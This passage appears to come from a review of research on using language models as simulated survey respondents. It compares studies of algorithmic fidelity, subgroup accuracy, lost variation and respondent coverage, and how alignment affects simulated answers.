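Hullman and colleagues recommend combining human and simulated answers. In the simplest version, a researcher collects human answers from a random subset of cases, simulates all of them, and subtracts the model's average error:

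estimate = average of all simulated answers − (average simulated answer in the subset − average human answer in the subset)

Under stated assumptions, this gives an unbiased estimate even when the model is biased. So far, however, it has only modestly reduced the number of human responses needed. In one study of moral dilemmas, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones gave the precision of at most 11,275 human decisions.

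Horton and colleagues do not cite this paper, but in their revision they in effect reply to it. They agree that unbiased estimates require human data, but argue that exploration needs far less proof because a wrong lead wastes only the follow-up study that exposes it. They add that social scientists are themselves poor at predicting experimental results, so a simulation needs only to improve on their guesses. They recommend choosing a model for a new setting by first testing it on related tasks where human data exist, as they did with the dictator games.

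Hullman and colleagues accept that exploration is less risky but doubt that it will always save effort. Most ideas researchers might test are wrong, and many real effects are small, so a slight bias in the model can produce a long list of false leads. They cite a replication of 156 experiments in which simulations with language models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that were not significant in the human data. If one model had both rates, a significant simulated result would barely help researchers choose which ideas to pursue.

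Significance is a poor filter here anyway, because a researcher can simulate enough participants to make almost any difference significant. The *Nature* results suggest that the relative size of simulated effects is more informative. Hullman and colleagues propose that laboratories report how they used simulations to choose studies and what the human participants then did, so that researchers can learn how far to trust such rankings in each field.

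## How survey researchers have used, measured and revised the idea

By 2025 silicon sampling was common, and Lyman and colleagues refer to hundreds of projects that relied on it. Argyle and colleagues noted that the annual meeting of the American Political Science Association had 10 papers using generative AI in 2023 and more than 100 in 2024. The term "algorithmic fidelity" spread with the method and appears in the titles of studies of American climate opinion and German public opinion. But researchers who borrowed the term often changed its meaning.

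### From a property of the model to a property of its answers

The original definition concerns relationships, but in a 2023 article in *Science*, Igor Grossmann and colleagues wrote about the fidelity of training data. The fidelity of the data may affect the model's fidelity but doesn't measure it, because a model could learn from perfectly representative text and still attribute opinions to the wrong people.

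*Framework-Based Qualitative Analysis of Free Responses of Large Language Models*, also from 2023, treated algorithmic fidelity as a condition for valid research with simulated interviews. If a model has enough of it, themes found in its interviews may also hold for real people. The study compared GPT-3.5's interviews with human ones and found similar themes but a very different structure and tone. It compared the content of the interviews, and two sets can share themes even if different kinds of people raise them in each set.

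In 2024, Lee and coauthors stayed closer to the original idea when they applied it to opinions on global warming. According to *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi, 2026), the 2024 study showed that fidelity can depend on whether the prompt includes facts relevant to the issue as well as demographic ones. This finding concerns relationships, but only those between a person's characteristics and their opinions on one subject.

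In a 2026 paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Arif Khan and coauthors measure fidelity as the distance between human and simulated answer distributions, and ask whether that distance is equal across groups. If the distance is zero within every group, the model has the relationship between group and answer exactly right, but it could still combine answers to different questions wrongly. For example, it might give the right share of rural women who oppose gun control and the right share who oppose abortion, yet assign the two views to different women when the same women actually hold both. Equal distances across groups also don't show that a model is accurate, because it could be equally wrong about every group.

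In *Beyond the Mean*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) divide algorithmic fidelity into three types. Marginal fidelity is whether the overall split of answers matches the human one, individual fidelity is whether each simulated person matches their human counterpart, and structural fidelity is whether the relationships between characteristics and answers match. Only structural fidelity corresponds to the original Pattern Correspondence.

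Researchers have also revised what they attribute fidelity to. Argyle's team originally attributed it to a model within a domain such as American politics. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues argue that researchers must establish the properties of a synthetic sample for the specific procedure that generated it, including the model version, prompt and settings. Cummins got widely varying results from defensible set-ups, which supports this narrower view.

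### Totals and subgroups

In September 2026, the Pew Research Center, a large US polling organisation, published one of the most prominent tests, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith and colleagues, 2026). It used "digital twins", simulated respondents that were each given a profile. The twins estimated overall opinion poorly and did especially badly for some subgroups, including Republicans and Black adults. A companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that the simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

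Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* describes the opposite error in a simulator called THESEUS, which pulled every group towards an even split. Its estimates were off by 6.6 percentage points overall, but by 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. The overall error was smaller because the errors for the two parties ran in opposite directions and largely cancelled out. Verasight, which ran the test, has an interest in the outcome because it sells surveys of real people.

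THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Trump, and within 1.8 on which party people would vote for in congressional elections. On newer or less prominent questions it was off by as much as 12.8 points. Vote choice is among the most heavily polled subjects in the United States, so GPT-3's early success with it may be a poor guide to other topics. Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, because a larger sample reduces chance error but not the model's bias.

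Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, tested three leading models against ten U.S. and Canadian surveys covering seven areas, from health to politics. The models exaggerated differences between groups in some areas and understated them in others. They were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no job, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question.

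Ratto also compared the models with a rule that gives every group the survey's average answer, and the rule was more accurate. A model can be less accurate than this rule even when it puts the groups in the right order. If 60 percent of one group and 50 percent of another support a policy, the average of 55 is wrong by 5 points for each, while a model that answers 75 and 45 is wrong by 15 and 5. The rule also uses the human survey's result, which a researcher with only a silicon sample would not have. Still, the models rarely reproduced which groups differed most, so their group answers were a weak guide even to relative differences.

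### Variation and regression relationships

In May 2026, Pew Research Center summarised earlier studies as finding that AI estimates stereotype groups but also understate disagreement in public opinion. These two findings may seem to conflict, since larger gaps between groups should mean more disagreement. The total variance of an answer Y, however, has two parts:

Var(Y) = variance between group averages + average variance within groups

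Suppose people rate a politician from 0 to 100. Democrats give an average of 70 and Republicans 40, with a standard deviation of 25 in each party. If the parties are equally large, the total variance is 15² + 25² = 850. A model that gives averages of 75 and 35, with a standard deviation of only 5 in each party, has a total variance of 20² + 5² = 425. It widens the gap between the parties from 30 to 40 points but halves the total variance. A researcher who used this variance to decide how many people to survey would recruit half as many as they needed.

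Bisbee and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, found this loss of variation in GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model. They gave the model personas with demographic and political characteristics, and asked each one how warmly it felt towards social and political groups. The average ratings were close to those in the ANES, but the simulated ratings varied less. Many regression coefficients, which estimate how much a rating changes with a characteristic such as age or party, also differed significantly from the human ones. About a third of the coefficients that differed had the opposite sign, so a characteristic that went with warmer feelings among people went with colder ones in the simulation. The results also changed when the researchers altered the prompt slightly or repeated the same prompt over a three-month period.

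GPT-3.5 is out of date, and these numbers shouldn't be applied to current models, but newer studies show the same gap between averages and relationships. Choi and colleagues used a South Korean survey from May 2020 in which 1,466 people rated the accuracy of 36 claims about COVID-19, half of them false. Each person's discernment score is their average rating for the true claims minus their average for the false ones. The team let its methods learn from at most 74 of these people, then simulated the other 1,392 from their characteristics.

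To measure structural fidelity, they calculated how strongly discernment correlated with each of twelve characteristics, such as age and political orientation, in the human and simulated data. They then compared the two sets of correlations with a coefficient that equals 1 only if both direction and size match. Four of their six methods show how differently a simulation can perform on each measure:

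| Method | Match in relationships (1 is best) | Distance between distributions (0 is best) | Correlation between person and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt without examples, one claim at a time | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Prompt with five people's answers, all claims at once | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Prompt with five people's answers, one claim at a time | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Model retrained on the 74 people, with an added classifier | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.37 |

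The prompt with examples and all claims at once ranked second of the six methods on distribution and last on relationships. With one claim at a time, the prompt with examples almost exactly matched the average human ratings (2.02 for false claims and 3.13 for true ones, against 2.04 and 3.13), but did much worse on relationships. The prompt without examples got the direction of ten of the twelve correlations right, but made them about 48 percent too strong on average. These results come from one survey and one random draw of 74 people, so the ranking of the methods could easily change with another survey or sample.

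A simulated sample can't both minimise its error for individuals and reproduce the full spread of their answers. The prediction with the smallest expected squared error for a person is the average of everyone who shares their known characteristics, so a dataset of such predictions has no variation within those groups. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues saw this when they compared four language models with conventional machine learning trained on real answers from a European survey on attitudes towards AI. The conventional methods made the best individual predictions and got the averages about right, but their answers varied far too little. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest individual error of the language models, while others sometimes matched the spread of answers more closely. Several language models also preserved much of the ordering of age and education groups on general attitudes to AI. Opinions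 about specific uses of AI at work were harder to reproduce.

### Whether the simulated people resemble real ones

Matching each pair of variables does not show whether any simulated respondent resembles a real one across a whole questionnaire. For example, half the public might say yes to nearly all of 100 yes-or-no questions, while the other half says no to nearly all of them, so that every question splits evenly. A program that tosses a coin for each answer would reproduce every split, but about 96 percent of its respondents would say yes to between 40 and 60 questions, which almost no real person would do.

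Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, devised a measure of this problem, the respondent coverage gap (RCG). They treat each person's full set of answers as a point and find the distance from each human to the nearest simulated respondent. To keep a few unusual people from dominating, they take the 95th percentile of these distances, and then divide by the same quantity for humans:

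RCG = 95th percentile of distance to the nearest simulated respondent / 95th percentile of distance to the nearest other human

An RCG of 1 means that the simulated sample covers the human one as well as a second human sample would. The team took 100 questions from the US part of the World Values Survey (2,594 respondents) and 100 from the 2024 ANES (5,453 respondents). They defined groups by up to eight characteristics and had six models simulate 100 people in each group. The models answered one question at a time and received up to three of the simulated person's earlier answers.

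| Source of the simulated answers | RCG, World Values Survey | RCG, ANES |
|---|---|---|
| Another human sample | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Statistical model of answers and their pairwise links | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Independent random draws from each question's real split | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| Six language models, with splits corrected | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |

All six language models did worse than independent random draws, which ignore connections between answers. This comparison favours the random draws, because they use the real split of answers to each question, while the language models had no human answers to work from. When Kumagae and Kaneko corrected the models' answers to match the real splits, all six did better than the random draws. The models therefore seem to have captured some of the connections between answers, but their errors on individual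 questions outweighed this. Even after the correction, the language models did worse than the statistical model of pairwise links.

The models failed in two ways. Some, including Llama-3.3-70B, produced simulated respondents close to typical human respondents but missed the less typical ones. Others, including gpt-5.4-nano, produced combinations of answers on the ANES that were unusually far from those of any human in the sample. Generating more simulated respondents improved the results only slowly. With 10,000 per group, the random draws reached an RCG of about 1.00 on the World Values Survey, while the three language models tested at that size were still between 1.09 and 1.13.

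Some existing tests of relationships cannot detect this failure. One such score compares patterns of answers across groups. Shuffling real answers to each question among the people in a group leaves the group's totals and the score unchanged, even though each "person" now combines several people's answers. The independent random draws scored 0.994, compared with 0.995 for two halves of the human sample.

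The Cramér's V test in the original GPT-3 work is better in this respect because it pairs two answers from the same person, so shuffling would weaken the relationships it measures. But it considers only two variables at a time. The statistical model of pairwise links came close to the human benchmark without reaching it, which suggests that pairwise relationships capture much but not all of what makes a respondent realistic.

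### Base models and aligned models

Lyman and colleagues, who included members of the original team, compared base and aligned versions of six open-source models. This helps separate the effect of alignment from differences in size or original training text. Their first study measured whether each version could adopt a persona and give opinions consistent with it, without refusing or adding moral commentary. The second repeated and extended earlier silicon sampling work, including the four-word task.

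They found that alignment systematically affected how well the models followed instructions, whether they completed the task and what their answers contained. Neither aligned nor unaligned models were better for every purpose. This fits earlier findings by computer scientists that alignment makes a model adopt a described persona more readily, which silicon sampling needs, but makes its answers less consistent when the wording of a question changes slightly, especially on controversial subjects.

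Alignment creates a gap between a model's probabilities and its training text. Lyman and colleagues note that the gap is smaller in larger models, but it matters for anyone repeating the original vote study, which relied on those probabilities. If an aligned model gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96, that figure may be a poor guide to how many people with that backstory voted for him.

The values behind alignment can also conflict with accurate simulation. Lyman and colleagues cite a safety benchmark that recommends caution when a model discusses unflattering statistics about disadvantaged groups, even if the statistics are correct. That caution may be sensible for a chatbot, but many survey respondents don't share it, and a model that makes them all sound careful misrepresents them.

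### What one success or one failure proves

In *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence*, Argyle and colleagues argue that a single success is enough to show that language models have a potential capacity, but a single failure doesn't show that they lack it. A failure could have at least four causes: the task may be beyond any language model, it may be beyond only the one the researcher chose, alignment may interfere with the answer, or the prompt may be poor. They warn against blaming all language models for what may be a bad prompt, and against continuing to rewrite prompts for a task that the model will never do well.

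This seems more lenient than the original paper's demand for repeated, consistent evidence, but the two are compatible if they answer different questions. One genuine success shows that some model can do a task under some conditions. A researcher who wants to rely on a silicon sample needs repeated evidence to know whether a particular model, with a particular prompt, does the task well on questions like theirs.

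The asymmetry becomes a problem when researchers try many set-ups. Cummins's study had 53 that gave usable results. Suppose a researcher tries 53 useless set-ups, each with an independent 5 percent chance of passing a test by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵³, or 93 percent. If the researcher could report that success as proof that the model has the capacity, and blame the prompts for the failures, the claim would be almost impossible to refute. A success should therefore count only if the same set-up also passes on new data.

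If a silicon sample has the wrong relationships, a better prompt might produce a better sample, but it won't make conclusions drawn from the first one valid. Knowing why the sample failed helps researchers decide what to try next. Kumagae and Kaneko ruled out several simple explanations by varying the temperature, the amount of reasoning, the number of earlier answers in the prompt and the strength of the model. Some of these changes brought the RCG slightly below that of the independent random draws, but none brought it below that of the statistical model of pairwise links. Kumagae and Kaneko did not test detailed backstories or models trained on survey data, so they didn't establish that the task is impossible for all language models.

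Argyle and colleagues ask researchers to report the model, how they accessed it, the date, all settings and the full prompt, so that others can learn from failures. The date matters because a commercial model can change without notice, as the shifting results from ChatGPT suggest.

In their view, what researchers need to check depends on the target of inference, the broader conclusion that the model's output is supposed to support. A researcher who wants to know whether churchgoers are more conservative than other people needs that relationship to be right, but can tolerate simulated churchgoers whose other answers don't fit together. If the aim is to sort voters into types by their answers to 100 questions, the answers must fit together, because otherwise the types would consist of combinations that the model invented.
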